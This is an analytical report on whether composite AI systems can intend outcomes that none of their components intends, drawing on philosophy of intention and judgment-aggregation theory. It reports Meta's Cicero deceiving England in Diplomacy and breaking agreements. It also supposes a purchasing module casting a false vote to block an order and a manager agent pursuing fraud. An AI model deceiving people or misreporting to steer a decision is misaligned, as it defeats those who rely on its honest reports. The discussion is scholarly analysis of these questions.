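# Whether an AI system made of several components can have intentions that none of its components has

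## What it means for a system to intend something

An intention is, roughly, a state that settles what someone will do and then steers them towards doing it. People have intentions, and ordinary speech and the law also ascribe them to companies, courts and governments. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether an organised group can intend something that none of its members intends. The same question now arises for AI systems, because many of them reach decisions by combining the work of several programs, each with a narrow job.

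Cicero, a system that a team at Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is a well-documented example. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate in private, making promises they are free to break, and then all submit their orders at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning module that predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's, a language model that turns planned moves into messages, and filters that discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position too much. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the human players' average.

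*AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, conspired with Germany to trick England. Cicero convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. The paper calls this "premeditated deception", and few people would object to the phrase if a human had played the same game.

It is harder to identify a component that premeditated the deception. The language model put the current plan into words, and its designers labelled its training messages using a model trained only on exchanges that looked truthful. The planner recomputed the plan whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played the newest version at the end of the turn. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it and be broken an hour later because the plan had changed. For later turns, the plan came from a model that imitates human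 play, not from the planner. The filters come closest to premeditation, since they could block a message that revealed an attack, but blocking a message does not amount to plotting against England. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accordingly treats the deception as a by-product of goal-directed dialogue in a game where revealing hostile plans puts players at a disadvantage.

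So either some component planned the deception after all, or nothing did, or the system as a whole did. Can a system like this act on an intention that none of its components has, and what would show that it does? The engineers call Cicero's plans "intents", but this doesn't help much, because they mean a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to.

### Intending, wanting, foreseeing and causing

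Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. Someone moving a handle might answer that they are doing it to pump water, and that they are pumping water to fill the cistern. These answers run from means to end, and Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that this reverses the order in which the agent reasoned. An intention also works like the shopping list in another of Anscombe's examples. If the list and the basket disagree, the shopper corrects the basket, whereas a detective who is following the shopper and writing down what goes into the basket corrects his own list.

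Anscombe's test requires the agent to know the answer to "Why?", and a fluent answer does not prove that it does. *AI Deception* records that when Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia, it also sent a message explaining itself. But the message was written by Cicero's language model, which receives moves from the planner without the calculation behind them. The explanation may have had little to do with what produced the attack.

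In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a "primary reason" for an action consists of a pro-attitude (wanting, valuing or otherwise favouring) towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone opens a window because she wants to do something that will cool the room and believes that opening the window will. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises Davidson's account as holding that the reason both makes sense of the action and causes it. Davidson later recognised that the account did not cover intentions formed before acting. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for the reason to explain.

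Michael Bratman describes an intention as a commitment that controls an agent's conduct, that the agent tends not to reconsider, and that shapes further planning. Someone who has decided to fly to Chicago on Friday stops weighing whether to go and starts comparing flights. Cicero's "intents" don't fit this description well. The latest one controls the move, but none of them lasts, because the planner replaces it at the next message. Only the planner's general preference for stronger positions persists through the game. If Bratman is right, the broken promise to England might show that Cicero lacked a stable intention, where a human observer would suspect a hidden one.

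These theories disagree about a good deal, including whether intention is a mental state at all, a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out at length. They do leave a usable core. An intention is a state that settles on an outcome or action and guides later conduct towards it. This separates it from three things that people easily confuse with it:

- Wanting does not commit anyone to act. A person can want two incompatible things with equal force, but it makes no sense to settle on both.
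- Foreseeing an outcome does not amount to intending it. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He intends to pump the water and foresees the deaths. (Many philosophers would still say he poisons the household "intentionally", so that word covers more than the verb "intend" does.)
- Causing an outcome is weaker again, even when an intention figures among the causes. Suppose a man means to signal his accomplice by shaking, and the thought makes him so nervous that he shakes. He intended to shake, and the intention produced the shaking, but by the wrong route: he did not shake intentionally.

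In this report, an aim is the outcome towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not the behaviour comes from an intention.

Some writers think no AI system has intentions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision, and that AI systems merely have their "intentions" set from outside. Yet Cicero seems to meet the representation requirement, since its planner computes an explicit forecast of what everyone else will do. An outside origin doesn't by itself rule out intention either, since an employee who takes over a goal from her manager can still intend to reach it. The requirement of conscious decision is harder to assess, because studying a system's components and their connections is unlikely to show whether the system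 meets it.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) counts something as an intentional agent if it can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. To decide whether a system is one, he asks whether this description explains its behaviour well. He borrows the method from Daniel Dennett, who observed that a human being is made of roughly a hundred trillion mindless cells. If people can have intentions despite being made of mindless parts, then having mindless parts does not by itself prevent a machine from having them. Dennett's version counts anything as an agent if treating it as one is useful for predicting its behaviour, and List concedes that many people will think this leaves too much to the interpreter.

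If Dennett's observation is right, it is ordinary for a system to have an intention that none of its components has, because a person can intend to go to Chicago when none of their neurons does. The harder cases are those in which the components may have aims too, since those aims can differ from the aim of the whole system.

### Components and decision procedures

A component is a module, model instance or agent that makes its own contribution to a system's decisions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines two running copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book the flight to Copenhagen. It is difficult to say whether the copies would cooperate or compete, so for questions about intention they count as two components, even though they are instances of the same model.

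A composite system is one whose behaviour results from several components and the rules that connect them. Engineers have a narrower term, "compound AI system". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses it for any system that performs a task using multiple interacting components, while *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) requires the system to include a large language model and excludes a model that developers have only trained further. Such designs are now routine, and compound systems "rarely invoke a single model in isolation", according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). Ordinary program code determines which model receives which request, in what order, and what happens to the answer.

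That code often contains the decision procedure, the rule or structure that turns the components' contributions into the system's decision. In Cicero, part of this procedure is the rule that the newest plan becomes the move. Philosophers of collective responsibility considered such rules important long before anyone built these systems. According to Fourie, Virginia Held thought that a collective with a decision procedure can bear moral responsibility but a random collection of people cannot.

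Four kinds of composite system differ mainly in how their components interact. In an actor-critic system, the actor proposes or takes actions and the critic scores them, and the scores affect what the actor does next. In a voting ensemble, several models answer the same question separately, and a rule such as majority vote determines the output. A language agent combines a language model with memory, a planner and tools, so that the results of earlier steps affect later ones. In a manager system, one agent splits up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results.

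### Three ways for many to have one intention

When people say that a group intends something, they may mean any of three things. These closely match the aggregate, joint and group states that Roelofs distinguishes in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*.

When people say that a group intends something, they may only be adding up its members' intentions. A group has a summed intention to do something if all or most of its members intend to do it. In Searle's example, it starts to rain in a park and everyone runs for the same shelter. The group's intention is just each person's intention to reach the shelter. Summing gives odd results for organised groups, as Margaret Gilbert showed with a case retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. A company sets up one committee on dress and another on telephones, and by coincidence appoints the same people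 to both. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others think so. The dress committee may well have a view on spandex, but the telephone committee has none, even though its members' opinions add up to the same thing.

Now let the people in the park be dancers who run to the shelter as part of a performance. Their movements are the same, but they are doing something together, and their intention is shared: it consists of linked attitudes that each of them has. Three accounts of the link dominate the literature:

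- Bratman builds it from ordinary intentions: each participant intends that they do the thing together, partly because the others intend it too and by way of plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them.
- John Searle puts a special attitude of the form "we intend" into each individual head, where it could exist even if the other participants were a hallucination.
- Gilbert holds that people who openly express their readiness become jointly committed to act "as a body", and that no one of them can cancel the commitment alone.

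Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits his account to small groups without a chain of command. It covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, so it would also exclude a manager with sub-agents.

A corporate intention is one that people ascribe to an organised group itself, whether or not any member has it. The closest everyday cases concern belief. Politicians under pressure from constituents might vote for a ban that none of them believes in, and observers would probably say that the group thinks the practice should be illegal. This example doesn't show a group intention without individual intentions behind it, because each politician intended to vote for the ban, but it does show that people can ascribe a state to a group when no member has it. People have long disputed whether such ascriptions are literally true of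 corporations.

Only a corporate intention can be one that no component has, mostly by definition. A summed intention consists of the members' intentions, so it can't exist if no member intends the outcome. A shared intention, on Bratman's or Searle's account, likewise depends on the participants' attitudes. Gilbert's account of shared intention is the exception. If two people agree to walk to the top of a hill and each privately gives up on the idea halfway, Gilbert says they still jointly intend to reach the top until one of them speaks, even though neither intends it any longer. Roelofs sees the appeal of this view but replies that the walkers' obligations to each other survive, not the intention. That seems the better reading where the question is what guides behaviour, since a commitment both walkers have silently dropped will not keep them climbing.

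### Three claims of rising strength

Statements that a composite system "did something nobody intended" run together at least three claims.

The causal claim is that the system causes an outcome that no component intended. Its truth does not show whether the system intended the outcome. In a traffic jam, every driver wants to get home, and together they bring the road to a standstill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a similar case, in which environmental damage arises as a side effect of many people's separate projects. No individual has enough impact to intend severe damage, and the polluters are too loosely connected to intend it as a group. Crashes caused by high-frequency trading programs look like another example.

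The aim claim is that the system pursues an aim that none of its components has. This requires purposive behaviour, which changes with circumstances so as to reach the same outcome. A traffic jam doesn't behave this way, because if the police open another lane, the jam clears and the drivers do nothing to restore it. But a system can pursue an aim without intending anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intentional action from merely goal-directed activity, and its example of the latter is a spider that Harry Frankfurt discussed.

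The intention claim is that the system intends the aim in the full sense, meaning that some state of the system commits it to the outcome, persists, and shapes its choice of means. Anscombe would add that the system must know why it is doing what it does. The aim claim also requires that no component has the aim, and the intention claim that no component has the intention. If a manager agent settles on a fraud and its sub-agents unknowingly carry it out, the system may well intend the fraud, but neither claim holds because the manager intends it too.

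Cicero probably meets the causal claim, since England ended up with a false belief and, on the engineers' description, no component had the job of producing it. The evidence for the aim claim is weaker. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 further games between Cicero and human players, who knew that a machine was taking part. The players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, against 7.1% of the messages they received from other humans. Yet an automatic detector found broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.2% of human messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those between humans. Only about half the cases it flagged were real, and a player can mislead without breaking a promise, so these figures don't rule out deliberate deception by Cicero. They do suggest that a message's seeming deliberately deceptive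 is poor evidence that it is. Supporting the aim claim would require showing that when circumstances change, Cicero's messages change in whatever way keeps England misled, which a count of broken promises cannot show.

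## How voting on reasons can produce a decision every voter rejects

Cicero is a difficult case because its components don't state their goals. Voting systems are easier to examine when every component gives an explicit yes or no, because we can compare those answers with the system's decision. An ordinary voting procedure can produce a decision that every component rejects.

### From the courtroom to the workplace

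The problem first attracted wide attention in law. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out that a court with several judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on what the judges vote on. For example, three judges might have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but he didn't breach it. Another thinks his conduct would have been a breach but the contract was invalid. The third thinks both conditions hold. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each condition and apply the law to the results, both conditions pass two to one and he loses.

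Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Others noticed it before Kornhauser and Sager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar problems to Poisson in 1837 and to Vacca, an Italian legal theorist, in 1921.

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the paradox can arise outside courts, in any group that bases its decisions on agreed reasons, such as a promotions committee. He named the general problem the "discursive dilemma". *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts that the measure would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and a third can't bear the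 loss. Each accepts the other two points, so every reason for the sacrifice passes by two to one. If the chair takes a show of hands on each reason and works out the decision from the results, the workers give up their pay rise even though all three oppose doing so. In the contract case, by contrast, one judge agreed with the verdict of liability.

The votes can take place months apart. Pettit imagines a political party that decides by majority in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September whether to spend more on everything else. A member who opposes new taxes and wants more for defence will want cuts elsewhere. One who opposes new taxes and wants less for defence can afford to spend more elsewhere, and one who would raise taxes can support more spending on both. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority decisions add up to more spending on everything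 and no new taxes. An AI agent that stores its past decisions and settles each new question by a fresh vote is in the same position as the party.

Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, insists that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. Kornhauser and Sager's doctrinal paradox is that two ways of voting in court can give different verdicts. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that the discursive dilemma is more general, because majority judgments on linked questions can contradict each other even if nobody has decided which questions are the reasons and which is the conclusion.

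### A purchasing system that overrules all its modules

The voters can also be software modules instead of workers. A shop's policy is to order more stock only if the current stock will run out, the supplier is reliable and the budget allows the order. Its purchasing system has three modules, each of which looks at all the data and outputs a yes or no on each point. Ordinary program code counts the votes on each point and places the order if all three points pass. In this premise-based procedure, the modules vote on each reason separately, and the results determine the decision.

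| | Will stock run out? | Is the supplier reliable? | Does the budget allow it? | Should the system order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Module B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority of modules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premise-based result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system places the order, although each module's answers imply that it should not. No module has contradicted itself, and the code has worked as written. The votes completely explain the order. Every premise passed by a single vote, so the order would not have gone out if any module had changed a single yes to a no. Whether the order expresses an intention of the system is a separate question.

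The reverse can happen when any one reason is enough. Imagine a monitoring system that should raise an alarm if the pump, the valve or the power supply has failed. Its three modules each detect a different failure. Every module's answers imply that the alarm should sound, but each failure gets only one vote out of three, so the system raises no alarm. Pettit gives a milder legal version. A court should grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. Two of three judges favour a retrial, but each for a different reason, so neither reason wins a majority.

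### How often the voters can all disagree with the result

With only two premises, the voters can't all reject a decision that the premises support. If a majority accepts each premise, the two majorities add up to more than the whole group, so at least one voter belongs to both. That voter accepts both premises and therefore the decision.

Three premises can each win a majority even if no voter accepts all three. In that case, each of *n* voters accepts at most two premises, so there are at most 2*n* acceptances. A majority of an odd number of voters is (*n* + 1)/2, so the three premises need at least 3(*n* + 1)/2 acceptances in total, which is no more than 2*n* whenever *n* is at least 3. With three voters, the premises need all six available acceptances, so each voter must reject exactly one premise, and a different one from the others, as in the purchasing table. A larger odd group can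 produce the same result if it splits into three camps of nearly equal size and each camp rejects a different premise. Four voters cannot produce it, because a strict majority of four is three, and the premises would need nine acceptances when at most eight are available.

A higher threshold also prevents it. If each of three premises needs more than two thirds of the votes, fewer than a third of the voters reject each one, so at least one voter must accept all three. List uses the general form of this argument, that any *k* majorities of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* share at least one member. Ruling out every contradiction in the purchasing system takes a threshold above three quarters, because the three premises and a refusal to order form a set of four judgments that can't all be true.

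If three modules vote independently, and each accepts each premise with probability *p* regardless of its other votes, the chance that each rejects exactly one premise, and a different one, is 6*p*⁶(1 − *p*)³. Module A can reject any of the three premises, module B either of the remaining two, and module C the last one, which gives six possible patterns, each with six acceptances and three rejections. The probability peaks at just under 2% when *p* = 2/3 and is only 0.3% when *p* = 0.9.

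The group's decision conflicts with most of the voters much more often than with all of them. At *p* = 2/3, all three premises pass about 41% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases a majority of the voters would have rejected the order. Adding voters makes conflict with all of them rarer and conflict with most of them more common. With five voters, the premises pass and every voter rejects the order only about 1.3% of the time. This figure tends to zero in large groups because at least one voter will almost certainly accept all three premises. But in a large group about two thirds of the voters accept each premise and only about 30% (two thirds cubed) accept all three, so it is almost certain that the premises pass and most voters reject the order.

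Independence is a strong assumption for AI systems. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that language-model agents' errors can be highly correlated, because the agents share training data, respond to the same prompts and influence each other. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority view groups of agents reached through discussion usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Copies of one model that nearly always agree will seldom reject three different premises, so 2% is probably too high for them.

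The chance of this outcome may be much higher when the modules are specialised. Suppose each module approves the premise in its own field only 30% of the time, because it has information there about what can go wrong, and approves each of the other two premises 90% of the time. The chance that every premise passes and every module rejects the order is then about 18%. These percentages are invented, but some experts are stricter about their own subject than about other people's.

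### The impossibility theorem

A designer might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule can do so if it keeps certain features of majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more that must judge two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". They assume that every member judges rationally and require the group's judgments to be rational in the same sense:

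- For every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation (completeness).
- The group never accepts both (consistency).
- The group accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts (deductive closure).

They also place three conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

- It works for every combination of judgments that rational members could submit (universal domain).
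- It makes no difference who casts which vote (anonymity).
- The result on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions (systematicity).

No rule satisfies all six.

Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat two propositions alike if they have equally many supporters. Suppose one voter accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does "not both P and Q", which the last two voters accept. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because it accepts P, accepts Q and denies that both are true. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" to satisfy completeness, since it has not accepted the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group does not accept.

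Larger groups have the same problem. In a group with an odd number of voters, the extra voters can come in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one vote to P, one to Q and one to "not both", so the three still have equal support and the same argument applies. In a group with an even number, a tie between "P and Q" and its negation is enough. The group must accept at least one of them, and because they have equal support, it must accept both.

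Dropping anonymity, the condition that voters be treated equally, doesn't help much. Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that the only rules that satisfy all the other conditions are dictatorships, in which one member's judgments always become the group's. Systematicity is a more promising condition to give up. List and Pettit concede that it is demanding, and it oddly requires the group to ignore votes about the budget when deciding whether to place an order.

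### What each way out costs

The best-known rules give different answers to the same purchasing votes.

| Rule | Stock will run out | Supplier is reliable | Budget allows it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | No view | No view | No view | No |
| Sequential, with the budget last | Yes | Yes | No | No |
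| Distance-based | Tie | Tie | Tie | No |
| Every module has a veto | No | No | No | No |

Majority voting on every question produces a contradiction, since the system would accept all the conditions for ordering but refuse to order. The premise-based procedure removes the contradiction by ignoring the votes on the order itself. It also provides reasons for the decision, which helps anyone who has to check it later. But it depends on agreement about which questions count as the reasons, and a voter who cares only about the outcome can exploit it. If module A's training had rewarded it for preventing this order, it could output a false no about the supplier. The modules would then reject the supplier by two votes to one, and the system would not place the order.

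A conclusion-based procedure counts only the votes on the order, so the system can never place an order that most of its modules voted against. But the system has no view about anything else. If asked why it declined, it could give a reason only by choosing among three modules that each give a different one.

In a sequential procedure, the system takes the questions in a fixed sequence and follows the majority on each one unless that would contradict an earlier decision. If it considers the stock, the supplier and whether to order before it reaches the budget, it accepts the premises about the stock and the supplier but decides not to order. To stay consistent, it must then conclude that the budget does not allow the order, although two of the three modules think it does. If it had considered the supplier last, it would have rejected the premise about the supplier instead. List points out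 that whoever sets the sequence can manipulate the result. In software, the programmer sets the sequence and may not realise that it matters.

Distance-based rules came from computer science, where researchers needed to merge contradictory databases. Such a rule selects the consistent set of answers that differs from the voters' answers in the fewest places. Placing the order differs from each module's answers in two places, the premise that module rejects and the order itself, for a total of six. Module A's answers differ from B's in two places and from C's in two, for a total of four. B's answers and C's also total four, and no other consistent set has a lower total. The system therefore declines to order, but it needs a tie-break to determine which condition failed.

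The veto rule in the last row of the table treats a premise as false unless every module accepts it. When a decision requires all its premises, this rule always gives consistent results, and the system orders only if every module favors ordering. The rule violates systematicity because rejecting a premise takes one vote and accepting it takes three. It is probably too strict for a system that orders printer paper, since one over-cautious module can block every order. It seems better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse.

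Another approach keeps majority voting and relies on the voters' disagreements following a certain pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the contradiction can't arise if an odd number of voters can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The middle voter is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are exactly that voter's. They are therefore consistent, and at least one voter agrees with all of them. The three purchasing modules can't be lined up this way, because whichever one is in the middle rejects a premise that both its neighbours accept. Discussion might bring a group of people closer to such an ordering, but a designer who deliberately gave modules different strengths has less reason to expect one.

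### Numbers instead of votes

Many AI components output estimates and scores, for which a majority vote makes little sense. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the theory to such judgments and mention combining AI agents' inputs as one application.

In the main example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All three agree that GDP is output per worker times the number of workers. One expert expects 116,000 euros per worker and 25 million workers, another 87,000 euros and 39 million, and the third 106,000 euros and 26 million. Their GDP forecasts are therefore 2,900, 3,393 and 2,756 billion euros. If the panel takes the median (the middle value) of each quantity, it gets 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros. But 106,000 times 26 million is only 2,756 billion. Averages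 are inconsistent too, because the average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion.

Their first theorem shows that changing the formula won't help. It covers any problem in which three or more answers can be jointly inconsistent even though dropping any one of them would make the rest consistent. No rule for such a problem can do all of the following: accept every combination of consistent judgments, return consistent judgments, treat all members alike, treat rival sets of answers alike, settle each question using only the judgments on that question, and keep its result when another member switches to supporting it. Treating rival sets of answers alike means that if some members can get one set adopted against everyone else, the same members could have got the other set adopted. The veto rule fails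 this condition because a single module can impose a no on the others but not a yes.

Dietrich and List then connect these conditions to honesty. A panellist who thinks the average forecast is too low can pull it up by reporting a higher number than she believes. If the panel uses the median instead and her forecast is already above it, raising her forecast further changes nothing. Their second theorem shows that if no member can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must settle each question separately and must keep its result when another member switches to supporting it. Their third theorem follows from the first two: no rule can meet the remaining four conditions and also be immune to manipulation. Manipulation seems to be a real danger among AI components only if their training rewards them for influencing the final figure, which designers can try to avoid.

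The last two theorems concern the median's accuracy. If members judge independently, are equally competent, and on every question are more likely than not to avoid guessing too high and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low, the median's chance of being correct rises toward certainty as the group grows. The chance of a contradiction then approaches zero, because true answers don't contradict each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since shared evidence can mislead everyone at once. When members only tend to be competent, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy usually levels off short of certainty.

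The stronger assumptions can easily fail in the purchasing system. Suppose all three premises are true and each voter recognises each of them independently with probability 2/3. Each voter is then competent on every premise but has only a 30% chance of being right about the order. With enough such voters, the majority is almost certainly right about each premise but wrong about the order. This is a good argument for the premise-based procedure. It also means that a decision every voter rejects may still be correct.

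### Decisions that no component considers

Most engineers would instead have one module forecast the stock, another rate the supplier and a third check the budget, and the purchasing system would place the order if all three returned yes. In this version no module rejects the order, because each evaluates only its own premise and has no information about the others.

When each module handles only one premise, the system can still do something that none of its modules decided to do, as in the voting case. But in the voting case, each module's answers imply a verdict on the order that conflicts with what the system does, whereas a module that handles one premise reaches no such verdict. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that every voter judges every proposition. Even a simple mechanism can produce an outcome that depends on more than any one of its components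 responds to. A bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys has two locks, each of which responds to one key, and nobody thinks the door makes a decision of its own.

Divided systems are nonetheless the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions phones that combine readings from several sensors and hospitals that merge patient data from different units. Cicero is also divided, with a separate planner, language model and filters. A typical weakness of these systems is that a relevant question can be one that no module checks. If the shop has stopped selling a product, all three purchasing modules may still correctly return yes, and the system will order more of it, because none of them checks whether the product is still sold.

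Most AI systems that vote do so on final answers. In the self-consistency method, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes as majority voting combined with step-by-step reasoning, the system counts answers and disregards the reasoning that led to them. Teams of agents commonly do the same after a debate. These procedures are conclusion-based, so at least one voter gave the winning answer. *Minority Sentinel* cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can still lock in wrong answers when the models' errors are highly correlated, but in that case most voters gave the wrong answer.

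More elaborate ways of counting votes can let a minority win, but they still can't elect an answer that nobody gave. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by each model's stated confidence. With weighted votes, a confident minority can win. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a design in which agents vote in small groups and a representative carries each group's result forward. If the representatives then vote, four agents out of nine can prevail by winning two groups of three by two votes to one. The same review mentions a system that averages its agents' scores when a task calls for a number, and an average can easily be a number that no agent gave. If two reviewers score an essay at 2 and 10, the average is 6, which both of them might reject.

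Some designs let a single agent make the final decision. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent reads its peers' answers and forms one conclusion. It could in principle choose an answer that all its peers had rejected. But the representative is itself a component, so at least one component would still hold the system's conclusion.

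A closer match to Pettit's workers would be a panel of language models that votes separately on whether a document meets each of several criteria, and approves the document if a majority votes yes on every criterion. Such a panel would be easy to build, and with three or more criteria it could approve a document that every model would have rejected. Its operators could check for this by also asking each model for an overall verdict and comparing those verdicts with the panel's decision.

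## Whether such a decision is the group's intention

If three worker-owners vote separately on each reason for a sacrifice, they can commit their company to it even though all three oppose it. Defenders of corporate intention say that the company then intends the sacrifice but none of its owners does. Both sides accept the vote count, so it can't settle their disagreement about what it takes to intend something.

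### Internal decision structures

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can have intentions of its own because it has an internal decision structure. As Fourie explains, this consists of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions, which together turn the acts and intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. French's example is an oil company whose executives must decide whether it will join a uranium cartel. Any of them may have a private motive, such as the hope of a promotion, but under the company's rules their vote counts as the company's decision. The same event can therefore be truly described both as a few people voting, each for their own reasons, and as the company deciding to join the cartel in line with its policies.

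This shows at most that a company can have reasons that no executive shares. The executives did vote to join, so presumably they intended the company to join. A stronger case would be a group that decides to do something none of its members favours. David Copp described such committees in 2006. Suppose a university committee may grant tenure only if a candidate's research, teaching and service are all excellent, and it votes on each criterion separately. Each of its three members doubts a different criterion, so all three criteria pass by two votes to one, and the committee grants tenure to someone whom every member would have turned down.

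Copp argued from the moral judgments that people make about such groups. Kirk Ludwig (2007), in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents*, reads him as arguing that those judgments require genuine collective agents. If the new professor turns out to be a disaster, people may blame the committee. But it is hard to blame any member, since each one answered honestly, followed the rules and thought the candidate should not get tenure. If the committee deserves blame that no member deserves, it seems that the committee must itself be an agent. A sceptic can reply that the members are to blame for keeping a procedure that works this way, or that the committee was unlucky and nobody is to blame.

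Since people can dispute the blame so easily, it is better to argue from the decision itself:

1. The group's procedure settles on an outcome, A, and the group's later conduct follows from that.
2. Whatever settles on A and is guided by having done so intends A.
3. No member of the group intends A.

It follows that the group intends A and no member does.

In the workers' company, the first premise would be true if the company hired an electrician, kept wages the same and later refused to spend the same money on a canteen. Groups often have good reason to behave like this. According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit's key claim is that certain kinds of groups face overwhelming pressure to hold views that fit together rationally, even if many or all of their members reject some of those views. For example, a company that promised its insurer new safety equipment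 and then spent the money on wages would soon have trouble finding insurance.

The second premise repeats the definition of an intention as a state that settles on an outcome and guides later conduct towards it. Critics who think that groups have only "as-if" intentions will reject this premise. The third premise seems to follow from the votes, but it is the hardest to defend for human groups.

### Members who vote with an eye on the result

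The argument assumes that members answer each question honestly. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, objects that they often have a reason not to. Like Dennett and List, he treats something as an agent if doing so is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. This works only if the thing mostly believes what the evidence supports. After water is spilled on a keyboard, knowing what the L key is for no longer helps to predict what the key will do, so one has to look at the wiring. Likewise, when a group's beliefs don't mostly follow the evidence, one has to look at its members to predict what it will do.

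Moen imagines a political party with three members who vote on whether emissions cause global warming, whether the party should support cutting emissions if they do, and whether it should support cutting them. All three believe that emissions cause warming. Two don't want the party to support cuts, so they vote against the cuts and against the claim about warming. The party then officially denies a fact that every member accepts. The members' wishes easily explain this denial, which makes no sense if we treat the party as a single agent.

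The example is weaker than it looks, because the two members don't need to lie about the climate. They also sincerely reject the claim that warming would oblige the party to support cuts, and their majority on that question already blocks the conclusion. Moen suggests that the lie could still be an easy safeguard in case other members change their minds. That is possible, but it gives the two members only a fairly slight incentive to lie.

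Pettit's workers have a much stronger incentive. Each reason for the sacrifice passes by a single vote, so any worker can save the pay rise by lying about one of them. Suppose the worker who doubts that the safety measure would work also claims that the danger isn't serious. A majority now denies the danger, so the workers keep the pay rise and the company officially believes that its wiring is safe, although two of its three owners disagree. All three workers oppose the sacrifice, and each can stop it. If they can guess how the others will vote and care mainly about the money, the company will probably never make the decision that nobody wanted. Strategic voting therefore does more damage than Moen claims, because it gives groups false beliefs and also tends to eliminate the cases on which the argument for corporate intention relies. Members of large groups have less reason to lie, because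 a single vote seldom matters, but large groups also seldom produce a result that every voter rejects.

List and Pettit's answer, as Moen recounts it, is to organise the group so that honesty is in the members' interest. Voting rules can achieve this if the members care about questions that don't depend on one another. If the members care about the conclusion, List and Pettit propose changing what the members care about, for example through a culture in which they admire people who judge each question on its merits. List and Pettit admit that this is difficult. Moen replies that a theory of group agency can't depend on unusually virtuous members, especially since List and Pettit wanted one that works for people "who behave strategically when this is expedient". He is right about many committees and most political parties. Courts may do better, because judges usually have to publish their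 reasons and may have to apply them in later cases.

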